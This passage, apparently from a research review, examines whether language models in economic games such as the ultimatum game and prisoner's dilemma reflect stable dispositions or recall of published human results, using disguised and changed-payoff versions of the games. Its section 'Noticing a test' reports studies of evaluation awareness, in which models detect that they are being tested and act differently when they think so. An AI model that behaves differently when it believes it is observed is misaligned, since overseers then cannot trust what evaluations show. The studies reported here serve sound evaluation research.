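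The researchers gave the original instructions to six recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, and asked each to infer the experiment and its expected outcome. A model counted as aware if it named the social phenomenon under study and described its mechanism, as judged by three models. The models inferred the aim in 65.2% of cases, with rates ranging from 60% for Claude Sonnet 5 to 72% for Gemini 3.7 Flash. A study failed the requirement if at least three of the six models inferred its aim.

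Game-theory studies did especially badly. The table shows the share of studies that met the requirement and the average of that share across the six models' separate verdicts.

| Type of study | Met the requirement | Average over models |
|---|---|---|
| Ultimatum and dictator games | 0% | 4.8% |
| Public goods and shared resources | 10.5% | 8.8% |
| Cooperation, reciprocity and trust | 29.2% | 22.9% |
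| Coordination games | 40.0% | 36.7% |
| All strategic games, including hidden-role and zero-sum games | 17.3% | 15.8% |
| Negotiation | 52.2% | 45.7% |
| Open-ended agent societies | 87.5% | 75.0% |
| All 576 studies | 37.7% | 34.8% |

Some of these groups are small. The percentages imply that about 14 studies of ultimatum and dictator games had instructions complete enough to test, and only five studies of coordination games did. But the result for bargaining is hard to attribute to chance, since models recognised the game in about 80 of 84 combinations of model and study. It is also unsurprising, because no other famous game has the ultimatum game's rules, so stating them clearly nearly identifies it.

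An earlier pilot by the same researchers, which covered 39 papers and used older models such as GPT-4o, found a recognition rate of 50.8%. They conclude that the problem grows as models improve. That is plausible, but the two rates come from different sets of experiments as well as different models, so the 14-point rise can't be attributed to the models alone.

The models recognised far fewer of the open-ended simulations. There are fewer famous results that a model could connect with a simulated village than with a division of $100. A match with the human benchmark is therefore hardest to interpret in the games with the best benchmarks.

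### From recognising a game to playing from memory

In one kind of recall, a model identifies the game and then produces its known result. Recognition is necessary for this but not sufficient. A model can know that people offer 40% and still offer what it works out, or what it would have offered anyway. Flint Ashery and colleagues say that the prompt may override what the model remembers, and a recognition probe cannot rule this out.

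The evidence from play supports them on this point. Average ultimatum offers ranged from 2% to 68% of the sum, which suggests that recognising the game does not determine how a model plays it. The comparison is rough because different researchers measured recognition and play on different models. Bin Tareaf measured both on the same models and found that recognition predicted none of the behaviour he recorded. DeepSeek-R1 offered only 25% in the answer that cited a human average of 30–40%, so published results entered its reasoning but did not determine its offer.

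A model that names the ultimatum game when probed may not recognise it when asked only for an offer. A correct answer to the probe therefore shows only that the model could have used its knowledge of the game. Failure is more informative, because a model that cannot identify the game when prompted is unlikely to do so unprompted. Such a model could still reproduce phrases or numbers that its training text associates with similar wording, without being able to name their source.

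Better evidence would come from changing whether the model recognises the experiment and seeing whether its behaviour changes too. *The PIMMUR Principles* comes closest to this test with an experiment on friendships among three agents. According to Heider's theory of social balance, such triads tend towards balanced patterns, such as three mutual friends or two friends with a common enemy. In the original set-up, the prompt told each Llama 3 70B agent which agents were friends or enemies, and 60.7% of 640 runs ended in balance. Some agents cited Heider's theory in their reasoning. When the researchers instead gave the agents personalities and made them infer the relationships from conversation, the share fell to 34.4%.

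The researchers conclude that the models acted out the theory when the prompt made it visible. The citations of Heider are good evidence that this happened in some runs, but the 26-point drop overstates the effect. Agents that have to guess who is friends with whom also have less information to use in balancing their relationships. The researchers also changed how they scored relationships, from a plus or minus sign to a computer's reading of the agents' descriptions. When they introduced the changes one by one, they reported a fall of 14 points with varied personalities and 26 points with the clues to the theory removed. Since 26 is also the total, the steps were probably cumulative, and personality would then account for about half of the effect. The experiment shows that recognition can affect a social outcome, but it doesn't give a reliable estimate of how much.

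### Noticing a test

A model may not recognise a particular game but still notice that it is being tested, an ability researchers call *evaluation awareness*. This is a separate problem from recall, because a model that has never seen a game could still choose generously because it expects to be judged on generosity, or choose the equilibrium because it takes the game for a reasoning test.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) gave twelve models 746 records of conversations and computer tasks, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked whether each was a test. Each model's score is the probability that it rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen record of real use, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored highest in its family. Li and colleagues regard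 these scores as an upper limit on what models notice unprompted, and leave open whether models act on what they notice.

Some models comment unprompted on being evaluated. In their review of earlier work, Li and colleagues report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being evaluated in up to a third of the runs in which Apollo Research, a safety-testing organisation, examined it for scheming. Anthropic's report on Claude Sonnet 4.5 found that such comments rose from 20% to 80% during training. A model may also recognise an evaluation without saying so. According to Li and colleagues, *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025), by Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues, recovered the distinction between evaluation and deployment from the internal activity of Llama 3.3 70B.

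Researchers can also adjust a model's internal activity, a technique called steering, to see whether awareness of being tested changes its behaviour. Abdelnabi and Salem (2025), in *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models*, wrote harmful requests in two versions, one with realistic details such as an ordinary email domain and one with obvious placeholders such as example.com. Steering models towards awareness of a test made them carry out more of the requests with placeholders, perhaps because they treated those requests as harmless. With realistic details, the effect differed between models. Awareness of a test can therefore change a model's behaviour, but the change is hard to predict and not necessarily for the better.

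These experiments concern harmful requests, not offers or cooperation. *AI Knows When It's Being Watched* (2026) is closer to social conduct, since it studies interacting agents that were told they were being observed, but the change it reports is in how the agents communicate. None of this work measures how much a model shares when it believes that nobody is testing it.

The gap matters because a standard economic game looks like a test. Users don't ordinarily ask a model to choose J or F for points against an unnamed player. Affonso, Tewolde and colleagues, and Polachek and colleagues all used Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose comments about tests rose sharply in training. Its high cooperation in Affonso's repeated games may reflect how it treats other agents or how it behaves when it notices a game about cooperation, and those games alone cannot show which.

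### People know these games too

A defender of the games can answer that human participants also come with prior knowledge. Students take part in many experiments, and some have studied game theory. Barrie and Törnberg raise the point themselves, citing a 1991 article by John Carter and Michael Irons, *Are economists different, and if so, why?*, which found that economics students reach equilibrium outcomes more often than others. They call this a human form of data leakage. The defender may ask why researchers who accept results from such students should reject results from models.

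One answer is that researchers don't simply accept participants who already know the experiment. *The PIMMUR Principles* cites a 1959 study in which Martin Orne found the effect he was looking for only among participants who could state his hypothesis. Experimenters have treated such knowledge as a flaw ever since, and they can reduce it by recruiting people who have never taken an economics course. They can't do this with a language model, because every copy was trained on the same text.

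It is also unclear whether economics students play differently because the course taught them to or because people who already think that way are more likely to choose economics. This is the question in the title of Carter and Irons's article.

The comparison does show, however, that a tendency learned from text can be a real one, which the leakage argument can lead people to overlook. An economics student who learns in a lecture that selfish players defect, and from then on exploits colleagues whenever it pays, has acquired a disposition. Everything a language model does comes from its training in some way, so a training origin can't by itself disqualify a move as evidence of a disposition. If the problem changes so that defecting no longer pays, someone who merely remembers the textbook answer will still defect, while someone who has learned to act selfishly will notice the change.

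Barrie and Törnberg doubt that disguising a game with unusual symbols would stop a model from recognising its structure, and suggest inventing games that cannot appear in any model's training data. *The PIMMUR Principles* instead proposes keeping the old games and using models trained only on historical text, such as Talkie-13B, whose training text stops at around 1930. If such a model shared money in an ultimatum game, it could not be copying experiments on the game, because nobody had run any by then. This would show that sharing can arise from ordinary writing about people, but not whether it does so in a current model, which is trained on both that writing and the experiments.

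## The same game in different words

Barrie and Törnberg doubt that unusual symbols can stop a model from recognising a game, but other researchers have tried to hide the standard games this way. A *disguised version* keeps a game's payoffs and changes its story, labels or layout. A good disguise should change the move of a model that only remembers the game, but not that of a model disposed to cooperate.

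### Making a disguise

The researcher first fixes the payoff matrix, the number of rounds and the goal the prompt gives the player. She then changes one feature at a time, such as the story, the names of the actions, the order of the options, the layout or the language. If she changed the story and the action names together and the model's play shifted, she couldn't tell which change caused the shift.

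Suppose she turns the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 0, 5 and 1 into a business decision. Two print shops in one town sell the same posters, and each must set next month's price without knowing the other's choice. The table gives their profits in thousands of dollars, with the row shop's profit first.

| | Other shop keeps its price | Other shop cuts its price |
|---|---|---|
| **Keep the price** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
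| **Cut the price** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Keeping the price stands in for cooperating, and cutting it for defecting. If the other shop keeps its price, a shop earns 5 by cutting and 3 by keeping. If the other shop cuts, a shop earns 1 by cutting and 0 by keeping. Cutting therefore earns more either way, but each shop would earn 3 instead of 1 if both kept their prices. In a repeated game, taking turns at cutting must also not beat steady cooperation. This condition holds because, over two rounds, each shop earns 6 if both cooperate and 5 if they take turns.

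The payoffs are the same, but the situation differs slightly. Customers gain when the shops cut prices, so a model that cares about customers might "defect" for their sake. Competition law also forbids rivals to agree on prices, so a model trained to be cautious about the law might cut prices for that reason. Both problems go away if the shops instead decide whether to help pay for a shared advertisement, with the same four profits.

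A story can also leave the payoffs unstated. *GT-HarmBench* (2026) tested 14 models on realistic dilemmas with and without explicit payoffs. Adding the numbers raised the share of equilibrium choices by 7.7 percentage points across the prisoner's dilemma and Chicken, a game in which each player wants to stand firm unless the other does too. Given 490 prisoner's dilemmas as bare payoffs, the models chose the equilibrium 91% of the time on average. A model that cooperates in a story without numbers may be responding to different payoffs from the ones the researcher intended.

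### Words that carry a social meaning

People also respond to how an experimenter describes a game. In *The Name of the Game* (2004), Liberman, Samuels and Ross had people play the same prisoner's dilemma under one of two names. Players cooperated about twice as often in the "Community Game" as in the "Wall Street Game". Their reputations among people who knew them hardly predicted their moves.

The players may still have had stable dispositions. Many people cooperate if they expect others to, and a name like "Community Game" leads them to expect cooperation. A person with a stable tendency to cooperate with cooperators would therefore play differently under the two names. A model's change in play can be explained the same way only if the new wording gives information about the other player or about what is proper.

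Early work on models focused on social stories. Lorè and Heydari (2024) had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 play several two-player games set among business people, friends and others. The choices of GPT-3.5 in particular depended more on the story than on the payoffs. *Same Game, Different Story* (2026) pools published rates for three models and four games, and estimates that a story about friends sharing raises cooperation by about 31 percentage points over a business story, even after deliberately reducing the models' sensitivity by 30%. But the estimate relies on reconstructed figures and no new runs, and in one of the four games cooperating is the better move anyway.

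Changing a game's story sometimes has little effect on how a model plays. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) retold a public goods game as a community project in which members made investments. Llama 3.3 70B contributed 93.5% of its tokens in the original and 94.0% in the new version. The paper concludes that the story did not significantly alter the core behaviour, but this understates the change in OpenAI's o1-mini, whose rate of free-riding fell from 69.3% to 45.7%.

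*How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (Lekeas and Stamatopoulos, 2026) most clearly separates a game's name from its action words. Four open-weight models played 50-round prisoner's dilemmas against copies of themselves, answering with only the name of an action. The original prompt named the game and stated that mutual defection was the equilibrium. The researchers first removed that statement, then replaced the game's description with a neutral task, then doubled every payoff and added one, and finally renamed Cooperate and Defect as Circle and Square. The table gives the first player's average cooperation rate.

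| Version | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 70B | Qwen2.5 32B | Qwen2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named prisoner's dilemma | 2% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Equilibrium statement removed | 3% | 100% | 100% | 91% |
| Neutral task, no name | 51% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Neutral task, new payoffs | 100% | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| Circle and Square | 72% | 52% | 36% | 47% |

The three larger models almost always cooperated when one option was labelled "Cooperate". When the options were labelled Circle and Square, they played a mix of the two that varied between runs. This looks like the habit, triggered by wording, that could also explain a generous ultimatum offer. However, "Cooperate" and "Defect" are both ordinary words and technical terms from the prisoner's dilemma, so replacing them removes both a pleasant word and a clue to which game is being played.

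Llama 3 8B, by contrast, defected when the prompt named the game and cooperated about half the time when it didn't, though the payoffs and action words were the same. Its runs varied widely, but when the researchers made it always choose its most likely answer, removing the name raised cooperation from 2% to 100%. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos conclude that it defected because it recognised the named game, not because it worked through the payoffs, which would mean it was recalling the textbook solution.

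They also used the 8B model's internal activity to estimate what it would answer at each of its 32 layers. In all four versions with the usual action words, the estimate swung strongly towards "Cooperate" in the last few layers before the final layer pulled it back. The swing disappeared when the actions were called Circle and Square. This supports their view that the words trigger the tendency, although they intervened directly on the internal activity to trace its link to the choice only in this smallest model.

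### Cooperation without the usual vocabulary

In *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026) found that cooperation persisted under neutral labels, so it does not depend entirely on friendly words. Their prompt described "an interaction with another agent" over "several rounds", called the actions L and R, and stated the payoffs of 3, 0, 5 and 1 in sentences, without naming the game. They asked each model for its move in the first round and after each of the four possible outcomes of a previous round, 50 times per situation.

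Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Llama 3.3 70B chose the cooperative option every time in the first round, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so 41 times out of 50. All five always cooperated after mutual cooperation, but they responded differently to defection. GPT-4o defected after anything except mutual cooperation, a strategy known as GRIM. Claude defected only if the other player had defected in the previous round while Claude cooperated, a strategy known as Forgiver. Llama still cooperated 13 times out of 50 in that situation.

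Pal and colleagues used newer models than Lekeas and Stamatopoulos, and their prompt reported at most one earlier round instead of up to 50. Either difference could explain why cooperation persisted in their study. The models could still be relying on recall, because the prompt kept the best-known payoffs in the literature, and a model could recognise the game from those numbers alone. The models' answers also resemble strategies that the literature describes by name. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) calls the options Blue and Yellow and changes the payoffs slightly, with a top payoff of 4 instead of 5.

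Small additions to the neutral prompt could also change a model's strategy. When Pal and colleagues added a line saying that the game would end with some probability after each round, Llama switched to GRIM even at a probability of 1%, and kept that strategy up to 50%. Claude played Forgiver with or without the line.

Claude's persistence would have lost it points against a selfish opponent. A player who always defects against Forgiver earns 5, then 1, then 5, because Forgiver punishes one exploitation and then returns to cooperation. That averages 3 per round, the same as mutual cooperation. But the 5 comes first, so any chance of the game ending favours the defector. If the game has a 50% chance of ending after each round, the defector expects about 7.3 points and a steady cooperator expects 6. A disposition should respond to such a change in the stakes, but Claude's play did not. GPT-5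 and Gemini became less cooperative in some situations as the risk of the game ending rose.

Pal and colleagues also tried nine one-sentence additions. "Maximize your own number of points" turned Claude, GPT-4o and Gemini into near-constant defectors, although the prompt already said that the final reward was the total number of points. "Be a saint" made every model except Llama cooperate unconditionally. These additions give new instructions more than they reword the game, and a model that follows them may still have a default disposition. But they show how easily an instruction overrides that default, as Tewolde and colleagues' selfish instruction may have done with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

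### Changes that should make no difference

A prompt's layout gives no information about the other player, so there is no good reason for it to affect cooperation. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested whether it does in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*. Two copies of a model played a ten-round prisoner's dilemma with the usual payoffs of 3, 0, 5 and 1, and the researchers ran each condition 30 times. Every prompt included a persona that described the player as strategic, trying to maximise its long-term payoff and looking for patterns to exploit in its opponent. They wrote this persona as a prose paragraph, a bulleted list or a small table.

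GPT-5.2 cooperated 98.2% of the time with the prose version and 23.0% with the bulleted list. In separate experiments, Ye and colleagues kept the prose persona and changed either the game's wording or the layout of the record of earlier rounds. The table gives the changes in cooperation in percentage points, which for wording and record layout are the largest differences between any two versions.

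| Model | Persona: prose to bullets | Persona: prose to table | Game wording | Record layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | −75.2 | −1.2 | 19.3 | 6.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −77.7 | −14.3 | 3.3 | 2.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −35.7 | −36.0 | 9.0 | 13.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | −1.3 | −7.7 | 8.8 | 1.0 |

Gemini's differences for game wording and record layout are not statistically significant, and neither are Claude's and DeepSeek's for record layout.

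The three personas differ slightly in content. The prose ends with "while staying competitive", whereas the list and the table make this a separate instruction to stay strategic and competitive. That could explain why Gemini cooperated less with the list and the table than with the prose. It can't explain GPT-5.2's results, because GPT-5.2 cooperated almost as often with the table as with the prose.

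The game-wording experiment compared the standard instructions with a moral version, which spoke of cooperating "fairly" or "exploiting" the other person, and a version that spoke of risk. The moral version raised GPT-5.2's cooperation by 19.3 points, but it also dropped the name "Prisoner's Dilemma", so the effect may come from either change. For a rise that large to be possible, the starting rate must have been 80.7% or lower, yet GPT-5.2 had cooperated 98.2% of the time with the same prose persona in the first experiment. Some other difference between the two set-ups, or between two batches of runs, must have moved the rate by at least 17 points.

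An earlier paper on these experiments, *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026), classed game wording as relevant to claims about cooperation, and persona format and record layout as irrelevant. Sensitivity to a relevant feature limits a claim to certain conditions, while sensitivity to an irrelevant one suggests that the result depends on how the researcher built the experiment. For GPT-5.2 and Claude, persona format had a far larger effect than game wording. Liberman, Samuels and Ross's players responded to a name that gave them information about the game, so their behavior does not justify a model's sensitivity to bullet points.

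Repeated play can magnify a small initial difference. If two copies of a model tend to answer defection with defection, one early defection can lead to more in the remaining rounds. Ye and colleagues also had each model play four fixed strategies, including tit for tat and constant defection. Switching from prose to bullets changed GPT-5.2's cooperation by an average of 27 points against these strategies, compared with 75 against a copy of itself. DeepSeek's cooperation changed more against the fixed strategies (10 points) than against its copy (1 point).

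The order of the options should not matter either, but in the SILICA experiments cooperation fell by 58 percentage points when the researchers swapped two options. Researchers can average over both orders, but the average does not match the cooperation rate under either one.

### Larger numbers and other languages

Multiplying every payoff by the same positive number also leaves the game unchanged, because it preserves each player's ranking of the outcomes and the ratios between payoffs. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (Han, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models' play stays the same too. The study built on FAIRGAME, a software framework that combines a file of payoffs and rules with prompt templates in several languages, so that researchers can run the same game under many conditions. Earlier work with FAIRGAME had found that payoffs and language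 affected play.

The prompts described a criminal interrogation, with penalties to minimise and actions neutrally labelled Option A and Option B. They also told each player that it was either cooperative or selfish. Five models each played ten-round games against copies of themselves in English, French, Vietnamese, Chinese and Arabic, with penalties set at ten scales from a hundredth to a thousand times the original. There were 10,000 games in total.

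| Model | Lowest cooperation rate over the ten scales | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37% | 45% |
| Qwen3 235B | 40% | 49% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68% | 87% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 44% | 68% |
| Grok 4.20 | 27% | 91% |

Some gap between the highest and lowest of ten rates would appear by chance, so Han and colleagues shuffled the scale labels among games 2,000 times. The shuffled labels rarely or never produced gaps as large as the real ones. The rates also moved in different directions for different models, so averaging across models hid much of the effect. People's cooperation changes with the stakes as well, but Han and colleagues note that such effects are usually modest and depend on stakes that are large relative to income.

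Language changed how much the models cooperated and how strongly they reacted to the scale. Within each model, the gap between the highest and lowest rates was about twice as large in some languages as in others. Differences between languages are hard to interpret because the Arabic and Chinese prompts listed penalties but told players to maximise their reward. In the original matrix, each player receives 6 if both choose A and 2 if both choose B. If their choices differ, the player who chose A receives 0 and the player who chose B receives 10. A player minimising these numbers should always choose A, which Han and colleagues count as defection, while a player maximising them should always choose B, which they count as cooperation. A model that followed the instruction to maximise literally would therefore look cooperative while pursuing its own score.

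The same confusion may explain why, in Han and colleagues' study, all five models cooperated more at the two smallest scales when told to be selfish than when told to be cooperative. Qwen3 and Grok did so at every scale. Han and colleagues don't identify a cause, but if a model reads the penalties as rewards, A becomes the cooperative move and B the selfish one, which would reverse its answers in this way. Researchers can make this mistake too. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2025), an earlier scaling study by part of the same team, presents the matrix as payoffs in which 10 is the best outcome but labels A as defection, which is correct only if the numbers are penalties.

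### What a disguise can establish

When a meaningless edit changes how a model plays, the standard score does not measure a stable trait. With this persona, GPT-5.2 cooperated 98% of the time in one format and 23% in another, so a researcher who tried only one would have reported a rate that did not hold in the other. An average over many formats might still be stable, as an average over many people is. If those formats resembled the ones used in practice, the average would describe a real tendency, but it would poorly predict the model's response to any single prompt.

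When a model plays a reworded game differently, it is still unclear whether the new wording prevented recall or broke a habit. Asking the model whether it recognises the disguised game helps a little. If it names the game in the standard version but not in the disguised one, and its move changes too, recall becomes a more likely explanation. If it recognises the game in both and its move still changes, the wording affected its choice in some other way.

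Unchanged play is harder to interpret, because the model may have recognised the game despite the new wording. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, could have identified the community project as a public goods game from its tokens and rules. If a probe found that it had not, that would be evidence against recall of the experiment, but not against a habit of generosity that both versions triggered. A researcher can make recognition less likely by changing the numbers as well as the words, but Han and colleagues' results suggest that new numbers can change play by themselves, even when the game is mathematically the same. The best move also stays the same however the game is disguised, so a model that recognises the game and recalls the answer can look exactly like one that worked it out.

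## The same game with payoffs that make the remembered answer wrong

A *changed-payoff version* looks like a familiar game, but its payoffs make a different move the best one. A model that plays from memory should keep making the old move, while a model that responds to the payoffs should switch. Disguising a game can't separate these models because the best move stays the same.

The change to the payoffs can be small. Whatever the other player does, defecting earns more with the usual prisoner's dilemma payoffs of 3, 0, 5 and 1, but cooperating earns more in the version below.

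| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 1, 2 |
| **Defect** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

If the other player cooperates, a player earns 3 by cooperating and 2 by defecting. If the other player defects, a player earns 1 by cooperating and 0 by defecting. A model that defects here may be repeating the textbook answer, but cooperation is much less informative, because a selfish player, a kind player and a player with a habit of cooperating would all cooperate. A changed version of the game is informative only when the remembered move is now wrong, and researchers have not always met that condition.

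### Variants of the 11–20 game

Gao, Burtch and colleagues (2024), in *Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates*, tested eight models, including GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Opus, on the 11–20 money-request game. Each model played in 1,000 separate sessions between February and April 2024. The researchers chose this game because it was less famous than others that test the same kind of reasoning. Most of the models requested 20 or 19, while the most common human request was 17. The final paper appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in June 2025.

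The researchers also tested whether the models could recite the games' instructions. The models could not do this for the 11–20 game, but they were generally perfect at it for classic games that also test how far ahead a player thinks, such as the beauty contest. In that game, each player names a number, and the winner is whoever comes closest to a fixed fraction of the average. Earlier studies had found that models reason at least as deeply as people in the beauty contest, and Gao and colleagues suspect that memory explains some of that success. Their evidence is consistent with this, but the two games differ in more ways than how well known they are, and a model that can't recite a game's instructions may still have learned something about how people play it.

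They then tried two variants designed for people. In the cycle variant, a request of 20 also earns the 20-point bonus if the other player asks for 11. In the costless variant, a player gives up the same fixed amount for any request from 11 to 19, so asking for less no longer means giving up more. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus didn't change their answers in either variant. In the cycle variant, GPT-3.5 moved towards 12 and Claude 3 Sonnet towards 19.

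GPT-4's fixed answers don't establish that it ignored the payoffs, because these variants are poor tests of that. In the equilibrium of the ordinary game, nobody requests 11, so nobody would collect the new bonus in the cycle variant, and the same probabilities are still an equilibrium. People do shift towards 19 in this variant, because it makes 20 a more natural starting point for reasoning. In the costless variant, people's requests don't change significantly. The results do show that a model's answers can stay fixed when the payoffs change, even in a game whose instructions it can't recite, so unresponsiveness alone is not evidence of recall.

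Later models play the game differently. Bin Tareaf measured how far, on average, a model's requests would have to move to match the human distribution, as a share of the range from 11 to 20. For Alibaba's Qwen3 models, the distance fell from 64% for the smallest he ran, with 4 billion parameters, to 6% for the largest, with 32 billion. The larger model may reason better, but it may also have been trained on more text about the game, since Gao and colleagues' paper prints the instructions and describes how people play.

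### Twelve small models, four versions of each game

Those measurements come from SILICA, Bin Tareaf's test suite. Starting in August 2026, he collected 9,115 runs from twelve open-weight models small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card. Seven of the models belong to Alibaba's Qwen family. Only one model, the 7-billion-parameter R1-Distill, was trained to reason at length before answering. The models played each game in its standard version, two disguised versions and a changed-payoff version, and then answered a recognition probe.

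In the standard versions, few models matched people. Bin Tareaf set the margins for a match in advance. In the ultimatum game, for example, a model's average offer had to be reliably within 5 points of the human average of 40. One of the twelve models passed that test, and none passed the equivalent test for the dictator game. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, every model cooperated either more than half the time or hardly at all, so none fell within the human range of 20–50%.

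In the public goods game, eight of the eleven models with complete data matched people's opening contribution of about half the endowment. By the tenth round, none matched the human figure of 15%. Seven contributed more than at the start, three contributed the same, and only Qwen3-32B contributed less. Simple recall doesn't easily explain this, because the literature that reports the opening contribution also reports the decline.

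The mismatch was even larger when players could pay to punish each other. This option raises contributions in human experiments, but it lowered the models' final-round contributions in four of the nine cases that Bin Tareaf could compare, by up to 53% of the endowment. The models that spent the most on punishment tended to have the largest drops in contributions. They weren't reproducing the published result, but they may have been reproducing something else, such as the idea that players punish each other in this game.

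SILICA also showed that these small models can change their play when only the form of the prompt changes. The swap of two options that lowered Qwen3-14B's cooperation by 58 percentage points also lowered Llama 3.1 8B's by 40. Writing a persona as a table instead of a sentence stopped Microsoft's Phi-3 mini from forming conventions in the naming game, which it had done in 90% of runs. Changes of form alone produced a significant shift in only 8 of 71 comparisons, compared with 56 of 111 for changes to what the agents were told. Still, changing a payoff also changes the text of the prompt, and a shift in play could come from either.

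### When refusing an offer pays 40

The ultimatum game gives the clearest test. In the changed version, a responder who refuses gets 40 points instead of the standard zero. A responder who cares only about points should refuse anything below 40 and accept anything above it. A responder who plays from memory should keep to the threshold people are known for, about 30.

These two responders differ only on offers between 30 and 40. Both refuse 20, for example, and both accept 45. In Bin Tareaf's original design, the proposer was a copy of the same model, and for seven of the nine models the proposer never made an offer in that range. He therefore dropped the proposer and gave every responder the same nine offers, from 10 to 50, including 33 and 37.

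R1-Distill played as the payoffs require, refusing offers from 10 to 37 in more than 95% of games and accepting offers of 40 and above. The table shows the highest offer that each of six other models usually refused.

| Model | Refusing pays nothing | Refusing pays 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 25 | 33 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 33 | 40 |
| Qwen3-32B | No threshold | 30 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 33 | 10 |
| Mistral 7B | 50 | 45 |
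| Qwen3-8B | Accepted everything | Accepted everything |

In the changed version, Phi-3 mini and Llama 3.1 8B refused offers too rarely and too inconsistently to have a threshold. In the standard version, where refusing always loses points, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen1.5-7B refused nearly every offer.

Bin Tareaf concludes that only R1-Distill has anything like a preference over outcomes, and describes Qwen3-14B and Qwen2.5-7B as moving part of the way. That seems too harsh on Qwen2.5-7B. If its 40 is read the same way as Qwen3-32B's 30, it usually refused offers up to 40 and accepted 45. Refusing 40 loses nothing, because accepting and refusing both pay 40.

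He regards Qwen3-32B as the best example of a memorised boundary. It showed a threshold only when refusing earned points, and that threshold was near the human value instead of at 37, the highest offer on the schedule that a points-maximiser refuses. It accepted 33 and 37, giving up 7 and 3 points. Whether this reflects memory depends on whether something else could make a responder accept 33 points when refusing earns 40.

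### Where a fair-minded responder would draw the line

Bin Tareaf's standard is the choice of a responder who cares only about points. People who refuse low offers also care about something else, and in 1999 the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed a formula for one such concern. A player's satisfaction is her own points, minus *a* for each point she is behind the other player, or minus *b* for each point she is ahead.

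Suppose the proposer offers *s* points out of 100, and *s* is less than 50. A responder who accepts is behind by 100 − 2*s*, so her satisfaction is *s* − *a*(100 − 2*s*). If she refuses in the standard version, both players get nothing and her satisfaction is 0. She therefore accepts when *s* is at least

100*a* / (1 + 2*a*).

With *a* = 0.5, the threshold is 50 / 2 = 25.

In the changed version, she gets 40 by refusing. If the proposer gets nothing, as after an ordinary refusal, she is 40 points ahead and her satisfaction is 40 − 40*b*. She now accepts when *s* is at least

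(100*a* + 40(1 − *b*)) / (1 + 2*a*).

With *a* = 0.5 and *b* = 0, the threshold is 90 / 2 = 45. This responder rejects an offer of 42 points and takes 40 instead, because accepting would leave her 16 points behind the proposer. She has a stable preference and responds to the change in payoffs, but her threshold is not 40. With *b* = 0.25 it would be exactly 40, and she would be indistinguishable from a selfish responder.

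The result depends on what the proposer receives after a refusal. If the proposer also received 40, the players' payoffs would be equal, *b* would drop out and the threshold would be (100*a* + 40) / (1 + 2*a*). This is still 45 for *a* = 0.5 and lies between 40 and 50 for any positive *a*.

Qwen3-14B's partial move could now reflect a preference. If *a* = 0.6, *b* = 0.5 and the proposer gets nothing after a refusal, a responder's threshold is about 27 in the standard version and about 36 in the changed one. Such a responder refuses 25 and accepts 30 in the standard version, and refuses 33 and accepts 37 in the changed one, as the model usually did. Nothing shows that Qwen3-14B has this preference, but its threshold can't be dismissed as a partly remembered 30.

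Even Qwen3-32B's threshold can be explained without memory. Suppose a responder doesn't mind being behind but values each of the proposer's points at an eighth of its own. When refusing pays nobody, it accepts every offer, which would explain why Qwen3-32B had no threshold in the standard version. When refusing pays it 40, it refuses an offer of 30, because accepting is worth 30 + 70/8, or about 39. It accepts an offer of 33, because accepting is worth 33 + 67/8, or about 41. A mild regard for the proposer therefore produces almost the same threshold as memory would.

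A further version in which refusing paid 60 could separate the two explanations. A responder with this mild regard for the proposer would refuse anything below about 54, while one using a remembered threshold would still accept 33. Changing one payoff gives only one new point of comparison, and here the two explanations happened to predict the same choice.

Some of the results don't fit any preference of this kind. Under the Fehr–Schmidt formula, paying the responder to refuse should raise the threshold by 40(1 − *b*) / (1 + 2*a*) when *b* is below 1, but Qwen2.5-14B's threshold fell from 33 to 10. A responder who dislikes inequality also has no reason to refuse an equal split when refusing pays nothing, yet Mistral usually refused 50, and Gemma 2 and Qwen1.5 refused almost everything. Misreading the rules is a more likely cause than memory, since there is no well-known result in which people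 refuse half.

### Why an average score misleads

Bin Tareaf also calculates a simpler score, how often each model's choice earned the most points. R1-Distill's was 98%, against a median of 61%. He warns against relying on this score, and his nine offers show why.

Either answer to an offer of 40 counts as correct, since both pay the same. A responder that always uses the remembered threshold refuses 30 and below and accepts the rest, so it is wrong only about 33 and 37. A responder that refuses everything is wrong only about 45 and 50. Both score seven out of nine, or 78%, which is well above the median, although the first is following the human literature and the second isn't distinguishing between offers. A responder that accepts everything, as Qwen3-8B did, scores three out of nine, although it could be following the textbook advice that something is better than nothing.

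The scores also depend on which offers the researcher picks. With more offers between 30 and 40, the responder with the remembered threshold would have scored worse and the one that refuses everything would have scored better. Plotting refusals across the full range of offers, with and without the payment for refusing, avoids both problems.

### Defecting when defecting doesn't pay

In the changed prisoner's dilemma, cooperating earned more than defecting in each of the ten rounds, whatever the other player did. The remembered move is to defect in the last round, as many people do and many textbooks explain, but in this version that move earns less.

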